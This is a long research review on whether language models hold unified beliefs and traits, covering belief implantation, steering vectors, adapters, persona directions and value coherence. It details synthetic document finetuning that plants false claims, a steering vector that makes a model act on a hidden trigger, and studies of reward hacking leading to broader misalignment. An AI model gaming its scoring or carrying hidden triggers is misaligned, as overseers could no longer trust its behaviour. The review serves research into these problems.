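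As also predicted, models trained on "worthless" were 6.9 to 15.3 points less likely than those trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own, such as a need for rest. The other predictions were less accurate. "Unlovable" had no clear effect on behaviour. Models trained on any of the negative beliefs were less confident and gave up more easily on hard problems. Models trained on positive beliefs accepted unfavourable deals in a negotiation more often, the opposite of the prediction.

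### Limits of the evidence

All these results, including those on behaviour, compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. A model that assigns "incapable" replies a higher probability than five alternatives might still write something quite different when answering in its own words.

The most serious problem comes from a check that Wu and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how probable each reply was after the bare instruction "Say something" and subtracted this from its score in the questionnaire. The shift towards the trained belief then fell to 6.1 points. Of the choices that had the trained belief's tone, only 35.9% expressed the belief itself, close to the 33.3% expected from tone alone. So training had mostly made certain kinds of sentence more probable regardless of the situation. This could be described as either a belief that affects everything the model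 says or a habit of speech. The results for "I don't know" favour the belief, because that answer was rare in training and models gave it in a task that didn't ask them about themselves.

On standard rating scales for self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy, the trained models' scores moved with the tone of their belief but didn't distinguish between worth, connection and competence. The shift also shrank to 44–88% of its size when the system prompt used in training was removed or replaced with the usual assistant prompt. The researchers didn't test whether contrary evidence would change the beliefs.

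The study also can't distinguish Beck's theory from others that divide beliefs about the self in the same way. The six beliefs follow Beck's three domains, so any of those theories would predict the same pattern. Two features of Beck's model didn't appear. The shift had no order from one level to the next, and a belief was no stronger in situations from its own domain.

People don't always meet this standard of unity either. Wu and colleagues gave a shorter questionnaire to 515 adults. How often people chose a negative belief at one level predicted their choices of the same belief at another level barely better than it predicted their choices of a different negative belief. Most of these people were not depressed, and such beliefs may be more distinct in patients. Still, overlap among a model's negative beliefs is not a fair reason to deny that it has a single belief.

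### Implanting a false claim

Facts are easier to test than beliefs about the self, because they have consequences that anyone can work out. *Believe It or Not* examines how deeply a model can come to believe 24 claims, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Its main method is synthetic document finetuning, which has three steps:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
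2. A language model turns this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all take the claim to be true. It then revises them.
3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetune a model on the mixture. The web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

They compared this with two other methods, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written. The other was direct editing, which finds where the network stores a link between two things and changes the weights there, for example so that "cake" leads to "450°F".

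The study divides belief depth into three parts. **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. **Robustness** is whether the belief survives doubt and argument. **Internal similarity** is whether the network's representation of the claim resembles its representations of things it learned in the ordinary way.

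Direct editing did badly because it often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. A system prompt did well on generality, but the model abandoned the claim when challenged. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what they really believed. The prompted model then gave the true result, but the model finetuned on documents still reported that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%. Finetuned models also mostly maintained their claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

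To test internal similarity, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, in this case to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most claims implanted by prompting or finetuning as true. A stricter probe, also trained on implanted claims, identified most of the false ones but missed the most plausible. This does not show that the model disbelieved the claims the probe identified, because the synthetic documents used many words for surprise and the probe may have detected those words.

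A finetuned model might also just be pretending to believe a claim. To test this, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true and put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It gave up the claim much more often than the finetuned models did, except when the claim was absurd. The researchers also trained a model on conversations whose system prompt said the claim was false and told the model to pretend it was true. That model did not believe the claim once the prompt was removed, so learning to act as if a claim is true has a different effect from learning that it is true.

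### Variety, reasoning and evidence

*Believe It or Not* kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied how different they were from each other. When all the texts were paraphrases of the same description, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as well, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Premise 3 of the pooling argument predicts this result. Paraphrases share their structure and details as well as the claim, so the model can fit them without changing much else. Varied texts, such as a news article, a recipe and a safety manual, have little in common except the claim.

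The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on how often the model gave the false answer. It switched between the true and false answers within a single chain of reasoning at most 10% of the time. For the cake claim, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still settled on 450°F. These models could reflect, but they did so using the same weights that training had changed. The researchers suggest that reasoning training may not reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs.

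Documents had more influence than arguments. When a web search in the conversation returned a full account of the truth, finetuned models often gave up the false claim. But a search result that supported the falsehood misled the original model about as often, so the models seem to defer to authoritative text in their context whether or not it is right.

### Why claims that contradict basic knowledge stay brittle

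The method worked less well the more a claim conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result of finetuning on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Survives most challenges, and the strict probe misses all such claims |
| Event before that date | Kansas voters removed abortion rights in 2022 | Survives most challenges, and the strict probe misses three of five |
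| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Survives most challenges, but the strict probe detects it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often fails when challenged, and the strict probe detects it |

A false law of gravity is the clearest case of a belief that a model uses in one task and rejects in another. Newton's law says that gravity weakens with the square of distance. After finetuning, the model used the cube instead when it solved physics problems, and the false law affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the cube law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false.

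A likely reason is that the model still has its old knowledge. The 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, and much of the pretraining text depends on the inverse-square law. For instance, planets could not keep stable orbits if gravity followed an inverse-cube law. The model uses the new formula on a physics problem because the problem resembles the new documents, but when asked to find mistakes, it draws on the rest of what it knows about physics, which still implies the old formula. By contrast, very little else the model knows depends on how Kansas voted.

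Two findings in *Believe It or Not* support this explanation. First, the probability the original model gave the false answer predicted how well training would implant a claim, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. Second, egregious claims gained most from extra documents. In one case, the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but trained for just as long, and the rate of belief fell from 80% to 50%.

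People can also hold conflicting beliefs that different situations bring out. Someone who knows that flying is safer than driving may still feel safe only in the car. But a person who notices such a conflict can resolve it and remember the result the next day. The model that rejects the cube law in one conversation will use it again in the next, because its weights haven't changed.

### What a sceptic can still maintain

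The two studies are good evidence that finetuning teaches more than wording, though several objections remain. Finetuning on a few hundred remarks about late buses changed how models answered factual questions, and finetuning on documents about baking changed their estimates of maintenance costs.

A model can pass many tests for a belief without having stored that belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in a marked place in the prompt. They then used the same place for claims the model had never trained on. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on the new claim without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. For most kinds of claim, it used the new claim in indirect reasoning nearly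 as often as models finetuned on that claim. Translating the network's internal activity into words also revealed little sign that the model treated the claim as false.

This model's weights contained nothing about the new claims. It had learned a general habit of treating whatever stood in that place as known. Generality and internal similarity therefore don't show that training has built a particular belief into the weights. Robustness better distinguished such a belief from the general habit, since models finetuned on documents about the claim resisted challenges more firmly. However, Sutradhar and Roger found that those models had also become worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts, which could explain part of their resistance.

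The strongest objection comes from what happens when training continues. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and models that learn it can become misaligned in other ways too. As with insecure code, an inoculation prompt that calls the cheating acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent it with a belief instead, by finetuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then defended this view in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably.

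If the model had really believed that such cheating was harmless, learning to cheat should not have made it worse in other respects. But after reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents meant to implant this belief. An inoculation prompt, which states the same idea, kept the scores about as low as those of models that never learned to cheat. The implanted belief did not have this effect, even though it had passed the behavioural tests.

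The documents could influence later training when they added a new association, but when they were meant to replace an old one, they changed mainly what the model said. Jose and Stastny finetuned the same model on documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link it had not made before. After the model learned to cheat, it also judged actions by their consequences more often in unrelated moral dilemmas. The gravity claim fits the same pattern. These experiments used one model and one set of tasks, and the researchers think that more documents, or more specific ones, might have worked better.

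Role play is a further difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and ordinary attempts to make it break character failed. It gave up the role much more easily when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or assigned it an implausible role. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, one sentence in a prompt can produce a belief that is fairly robust for the length of a conversation, so robustness alone doesn't show that training produced a belief. The experiments on pretending in *Believe It or Not* partly answer this worry, but only for claims about facts.

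Both studies also implanted one belief at a time, using data designed to express it, whereas ordinary training text comes from millions of people who disagree. Before Wu and colleagues trained their ten models, none had a consistent belief about itself. The belief that a model chose most often overall came first at no more than three of the five levels, and in six models it changed with the system prompt. A sceptic can therefore accept that training can produce something like a single belief and still doubt that it usually does. The degrees of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from the answers of highly capable models are evidence against this doubt, since nobody had implanted them, but they concern facts about a case rather than the model's own character.

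## What inside the network carries the tendency

If finetuning makes a model more careful with disks, drugs and contracts, its answers alone may not show whether one internal state or three separate habits caused the change. Researchers can test this by altering something inside the network and checking whether caution changes in all three areas or only one.

### Activations, steering vectors and adapters

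When a language model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text. In most current models, each layer computes something from a running list of several thousand numbers and adds the result to that list before the next layer uses it.

Researchers treat a list of neuron activations as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a network of three neurons. If texts about cats produce average activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those three numbers define a direction for cats.

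A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. They can calculate one by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from those on another, or train one by gradient descent without changing the model's weights.

An adapter changes the weights instead. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, the common kind of adapter, LoRA, adds a second term:

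$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Training changes only *A*, which has *r* rows, and *B*, which has *r* columns. α sets the overall strength of the adapter, and *r* is its rank. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, *W* has 16 million weights, while an adapter of rank 1 has 8,000.

At rank 1, *A* is a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, so the adapter adds α(*a*·*x*)*b*. The direction *b* is fixed, and only the amount *a*·*x* depends on the input. If that amount hardly varies, the adapter does nearly the same thing as a steering vector.

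### One vector in place of an adapter

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that higher-rank adapters can also end up this way. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on the hidden cities and unnamed functions from *Connecting the Dots*. They also finetuned it on consistently risky or consistently safe choices, then asked it which kind it makes.

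The researchers' adapters had rank 64, so within a layer they could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. The researchers examined the vectors that adapters trained on a single layer added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a given adapter, nearly all of these vectors lay along the same line. The measure ignored sign, so some could have pointed in opposite directions.

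Wang and colleagues then trained steering vectors without any adapter. On cities, functions and risk, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters on questions unlike those in training. For cities and functions, they added a constant vector, but only at the code name, such as "City 12345".

They suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many parts of the network use these representations. A vector that activates one of these representations therefore affects all those parts, which would explain why training on risky choices also changes how the model describes itself. On this account, most of the generality comes from pretraining, as it does in the character view.

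Some of the vectors had a readable meaning. For an adapter trained on safe choices, the words closest to the added vector included "cautious", "cautions" and words for lowering in several languages, as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions didn't correspond to any such group of words.

Two results complicate this explanation. Training for the same function with different random seeds produced quite dissimilar vectors. If the model had a single direction for the function, one would expect training to find it each time, unless many different vectors have the same effect on later layers. Also, adapters on all layers hardly generalised on cities and functions, while adapters on one well-chosen layer did better. The researchers suspect that smaller adapters overfit less. If so, the compact cause appeared partly because they had restricted what training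 could change, and ordinary finetuning might not produce it.

### How a constant vector can have selective effects

One might expect a constant push towards caution to make a model hesitant about everything. That would be true if the rest of the network responded in proportion to the push, but networks contain thresholds. Suppose a later unit produces a warning of strength

$$\max(0,\; s + v - 1)$$

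where *s* is how irreversible the action appears and *v* is the push. Let *s* be 0.9 for wiping a disk and 0.1 for changing a font. Without a push, the unit produces no warning in either case. With a push of 0.5, the warning is 0.4 for the disk and still zero for the font.

Wang and colleagues found a stronger example of this. They trained a model to choose risky options if the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe options otherwise. A single vector, which they always added at the last token before the answer, was enough to make the model choose correctly almost every time on new prompts of the same kind.

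Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism that lets a network use information from earlier words. The vector may change the attention queries at the last token, which determine which information the network takes from those words, so that it picks up the trigger if there is one. The trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's queries in every layer, which supports this explanation, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Neither the vector nor an adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, so the experiment shows conditional behaviour without the wider generalisation seen in the other tasks.

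### Separate directions for bets and code

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would still let a model describe a behaviour it had learned. They trained models to take risky bets, to write insecure code, or to play a word game in which the model tries to get the user to say a particular word without saying it itself. None of the training data described these behaviours. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model described its behaviour correctly.

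| Change to the model | Risky bets | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Steering vector taken from an adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that one vector recovers nearly all of the behaviour, but these scores cover only the model's descriptions of itself. One question was whether the model preferred risk or safety. A vector that made the word "risk" more likely in any context would produce the right answer without any self-knowledge. This explanation is less obvious for another question, where the answer was a number from 0 to 100.

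They also trained two copies of the same coding model, one on bets and one on code, and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities were between −0.27 and 0.19. This alone doesn't show that the causes are separate, since Wang and colleagues got dissimilar vectors for a single function. Better evidence comes from testing each set of vectors in the other domain. With the bet vectors, the model described itself as writing insecure code in only 18 to 22% of answers, and with the code vectors, it described itself as a risk-taker in 10 to 11%. Removing everything the bet vectors shared with the code vectors left the bet vectors' own effect almost intact, at 92 to 100%.

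This may be evidence against a general recklessness that covers both money and software. It doesn't show that traits in general lack a single cause, because a person can gamble and still write careful code. Comparing the same trait in two domains, such as caution about deleting files and about giving medicines, would be more informative.

### Is a constant push enough to be a state?

A steering vector is a good candidate for the state behind a tendency, because the same few thousand numbers change both which bets a model takes and what it says about its attitude to risk. We would have no reason to expect this if the two behaviors were unrelated habits.

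On the other hand, a constant vector may be too simple. By itself, it can't respond to new evidence or distinguish deleting data that is backed up from deleting data that isn't. Similarly, wine can make someone talk louder, bet more and drive faster, but it isn't a belief that risks are worth taking, and its effects depend on the brain it acts on.

Both sides can agree that a simple intervention may act on a complicated mechanism. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train one steering vector per layer, with all weights frozen. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of school problems rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% when they trained all the weights. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, since only answers in a marked box counted. Still, doing arithmetic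 clearly involves more than adding a constant vector. Sinii and colleagues infer that training brings out skills the model already has, but they assume that a vector can only amplify what is already there.

Another ability, detecting vectors added to a model's activations, shows this more clearly. In the 2026 paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers added a vector for a concept such as bread and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. They traced successful detection to features in earlier layers that respond to the added vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

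A vector and its exact opposite both triggered detection for 23% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, which couldn't happen if detection depended on a single direction. Even so, training one added vector raised the detection rate on new concepts by 75 percentage points.

Several further experiments would help to decide between the two readings:

- **Removing the direction.** Adding a vector shows that it is sufficient to produce caution. Researchers could also take a model that became cautious through ordinary training and delete the direction from its activations. If caution then disappeared in every subject, the trait would depend on that direction.
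- **Changing the facts.** Activity along the direction should be high before an irreversible deletion and fall when the user shows that a backup exists. This would suggest that the vector acts on a state that represents something about the situation.
- **Following the effects.** If repeated training gives dissimilar vectors, researchers could check whether they all affect the same units in later layers. One state with several ways of activating it would then explain the dissimilarity.
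- **Testing a belief.** Researchers could extract a vector from the "incapable" adapters of Wu and colleagues and see whether it alone makes a model answer "I don't know" more often.

### Directions for whole characters

In the experiments on bets and code, researchers created a new tendency and then looked for its cause. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for structure that models already have in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. For each role they averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role, then calculated the directions in which these averages differed most.

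In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was close to one end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and those of the other roles.

Moving activations along this axis changes behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with instructions to play a villain. In two of the models, the researchers also tried intervening only when activity along the axis fell below its usual range. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without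 lowering performance on tests of other abilities.

Steering along the axis also affects pretrained models that have had no training as assistants. Steering them towards the Assistant end made them complete "My job is to" more often with helping professions, such as therapist, and less often with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits its traits mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, as Marks and colleagues would predict.

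One axis doesn't determine a character, however. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant along it, but models playing the demon give more harmful answers. Together, all the directions the researchers found for roles account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations, and much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answer. A model's position on the axis also depends strongly on the user's latest message, so it may reflect which character fits the context more than a lasting property of the model.

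Straight directions may also be an oversimplification. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimates that the activations for different personas lie on a curved surface with about 15 to 23 dimensions. On such a surface, the same direction might change two very different characters in different ways. But even 23 dimensions is few compared with the thousands of numbers in the activations, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes low dimensionality as a sign that persona vectors belong to a common structure.

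### Traits in the weights

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scaling an adapter up strengthened its effect, and multiplying it by −1 reversed the effect. Reversing the adapter for high neuroticism made Gemma 3 27B show less frustration with impossible puzzles. Adding an adapter for low conscientiousness to one for high extraversion produced roughly both changes.

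These results don't show that each trait has a single cause, because an adapter that contained a hundred unrelated habits would produce them too. As long as a model responds almost linearly to a small change in its weights, reversing the change reverses all its effects, and adding two changes adds their effects. A more informative result is that the traits remained strong with rank-1 adapters, which have only a single direction for each weight matrix.

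The traits also affected each other, and the training had side effects. A control adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged still altered how often Llama 3.1 8B wrongly apologised when a user contradicted it. The adapter for high agreeableness had only a slightly larger effect.

Human personality categories may not suit models well. Baines and colleagues collected 2,500 conversations and appended a questionnaire to each, then looked for groups of answers that varied together. They found four: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, and both reduced epistemic caution.

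A different method removes connections from the network. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, ran a small set of example texts for each persona through a model. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average activity of its input, kept the highest-scoring weights, and set the rest to zero. The method requires no training. On questions about power-seeking, their best version of Llama 2 13B gave the answer that fitted the persona 56.5% of the time, compared with 41% for prompting and 64% for finetuning.

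To test which layers carried a persona, Ye and colleagues restored the deleted weights one layer at a time. Restoring most attention layers had almost no effect. Restoring certain other layers moved the model partway back to its original personality, but no single layer reversed the change completely. A trait may therefore have a common basis spread over many layers.

The subnetworks for opposite traits were nearly identical, differing by only 0.8 to 1.3% on average, and some similar personality types failed to separate. The intervention is also drastic, since it can delete up to 60% of the connections in a layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that this could damage abilities in ways that broad tests miss, whereas a steering vector leaves the weights intact. The layers that matter in the reduced network may also differ from those that carry the trait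 in the original.

### How much interpretability can establish

All these methods find something that influences a trait, but none fully explains how the network produces the trait. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for such an explanation, but it has proven difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced a shift to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

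Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL seemed to have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replies in the same article that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with another.

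If one vector increases a model's caution about files, medicines and money, then caution in these areas has at least one cause in common. Researchers can establish this without understanding the rest of the network. But the experiment would give the same result if separate habits also contributed in each area, so it doesn't show that the common cause is the only one.

A newer method might help find such contributions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Researchers could compare the descriptions before and after training on caution, and check whether the same idea appears when the subject changes from disks to drugs. However, the training doesn't directly reward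 true descriptions, only accurate reconstruction, so researchers would still have to confirm any idea they found by altering the activations.

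## Whether tendencies hold from one situation to another

Even if a single direction in the network makes a model cautious, the model may be cautious in one situation and bold in another, because the context and the rest of the network also affect its answers. How consistent models appear depends on what researchers compare. Suppose model A takes the risky option in 20% of medical cases and 40% of financial ones, while model B takes it in 30% and 50%. If researchers rank the models, they would find perfect consistency, because A is more cautious than B in both fields. But they would also find that each model takes the risky option 20 percentage points more often in financial cases than in medical ones.

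### Sixteen requests about the same case

Smolin and Wilder measured whether a model's answers to different requests about the same case were consistent with each other. Besides the kidney patients, they used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. They also used descriptions of social science experiments, for which models predicted which of two conditions would have the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 requests about every case.

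The method assumes that one degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no request,

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes}) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where the logit of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each request. Because *b* must be positive, a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely, which stops the formula from fitting just any pattern of answers. With *z* inferred from some of the answers, the formula's predictions of the others put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and a second hidden number didn't improve them.

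Many of the requests described the same decision in different terms. Telling a model to act if the probability is above 20% is equivalent to offering it a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, because the bet breaks even at 20% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Weaker models often needed a higher probability estimate to accept the bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

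One shared state would explain these results, but so would 16 separate calculations that each use the patient's data well, because they would all track the same facts. Some of the consistency lasts only as long as the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. The weights were the same throughout, so a model's answers can reflect one coherent view of a patient in one conversation and a different one in the next.

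### Risk attitudes in three tasks

Chance is a poor explanation for the stable order that Sun and colleagues found among five of their six models. Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the agreement look better than it was. But five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so the chance that three random orders all match is 1 in 14,400. Any one of the six models could have been left out, so the chance of finding a perfect match among the other five is at most six times that, or 1 in 2,400.

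However, the order could also be stable because models use the rating scale differently. Sun and colleagues measured how boldly a model acts at a given danger rating, so a model that tends to give high ratings would look bold in every task, even if it took the same actions as the others.

The models differed less from each other than the 100 people who did the same tasks differed from one another, so the differences behind the stable order are fairly small. The order was less consistent across tasks when the models were ranked by how sharply their actions changed as their danger ratings rose. Grok 4 was also inconsistent within a single task. In triage, it made its most common choice for a given level of rated danger only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

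### The same choice in an article and a Reddit post

Preferences look less steady when the surrounding task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose from pairs of options for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no writing task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, four subjective (such as which country has "better vibes") and two objective (such as life expectancy).

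For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether choices differed between each pair of settings. The difference was significant in 37% of comparisons (40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones). In Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question made a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%. The writing task therefore matters much more than the wording, although a significant shift isn't necessarily a large one.

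In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as a nuclear war, a gain of one dollar and a life saved. The order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Much of this agreement comes from extreme outcomes that would keep their order in almost any setting. Among outcomes that involve saving lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and between the two least similar settings it was 0.71. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a vlog, and for none in the other settings.

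The researchers also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of these exchange rates across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this spread comes from how they calculated the rates. Each rate is a ratio of two utilities, which are scores measured from "no change" at zero. If the utilities are 2 and 0.4, the rate is 5. If the smaller one falls to 0.2, the rate doubles to 10, although the model still prefers the same outcome. The figure is also larger because it compares only the two most extreme settings. Between two settings, the rate shifted by a factor of 1.55 on average.

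It is also unclear whose preferences these are. A model ghostwriting a Reddit post may choose the country that suits the user's post, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user expects. Leaving out the writing task doesn't solve this, because without it all five models favoured countries of the Global North more than they did on average.

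### When an improvement counts against an option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether making an outcome better ever makes a model less likely to choose it. They used ladders of seven versions of the same outcome, from worst to best. To give an invented example, the lowest version might be a law that lets newspapers criticise local officials, and higher versions might also let them criticise ministers, then the president. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated benefit, it should also prefer every better version to that benefit.

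The models compared each version of 100 outcomes with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. The seven versions of an outcome, ordered from worst to best, form a ladder. A ladder passes against an unrelated outcome only if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a ladder with rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90% fails because the rate dips from 50 to 45%. On average, ladders passed 59.5% of these tests. If dips at different steps were independent, that pass rate would imply about an 8% chance of a dip at each of the six steps.

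The models could distinguish better versions of an outcome from worse ones. When they compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. A formula based on a version's position in the ladder also put unseen choices in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the positions. The same data can therefore support both the claim that a model's preferences are predictable and the claim that they are incoherent.

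Ajayi and colleagues compared six of the models' results with and without written reasoning. The table also gives the share of comparisons that showed a statistically significant trend across the ladder.

| Model | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Significant trend, without | Significant trend, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
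| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Size made no consistent difference to the pass rate. Reasoning raised it in five of the six models but also made significant trends rarer in all six. This is probably because some ladders pass without the model's choice depending on the version at all. If the model always chooses the press law over a new park, however weak the law is, the rate at which it chooses the law never falls. Opus 4.6 had both the highest pass rate and unusually flat curves. The test can therefore overstate coherence as well as understate it.

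The most striking figure in this debate, a contradiction rate of 78%, comes from only nine pairs of answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three models with 7 to 20 billion weights four moral dilemmas, each framed in terms of duties, consequences and virtues, with three versions of each framing. They then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between versions. The 78% is 7 of 9 pairs of answers to a single dilemma, framed in terms of duties: whether to tell a dying mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Over all four dilemmas, their scores for each model work out to contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for duties, 7 of 36 for consequences and 3 of 36 for virtues.

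The versions were not equivalent either, since one asked whether it was right to lie to the mother and another asked whether it was right to tell her the truth. In one supposed contradiction, Llama 3.1 8B first wrote that the answer depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, which most people would call a difference in emphasis.

### What models say about themselves and what they do

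The link between a model's self-description and its behaviour is weaker still. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, which is about the rate expected by chance.

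The study's design may explain part of this result. For each model, the researchers looked for links between its self-ratings and its behavior across runs that differed in system prompt, temperature and random seed. This is like asking whether someone gambles more on days when they rate themselves slightly more outgoing. A model with a perfectly stable trait would show no link, because its self-rating would never vary.

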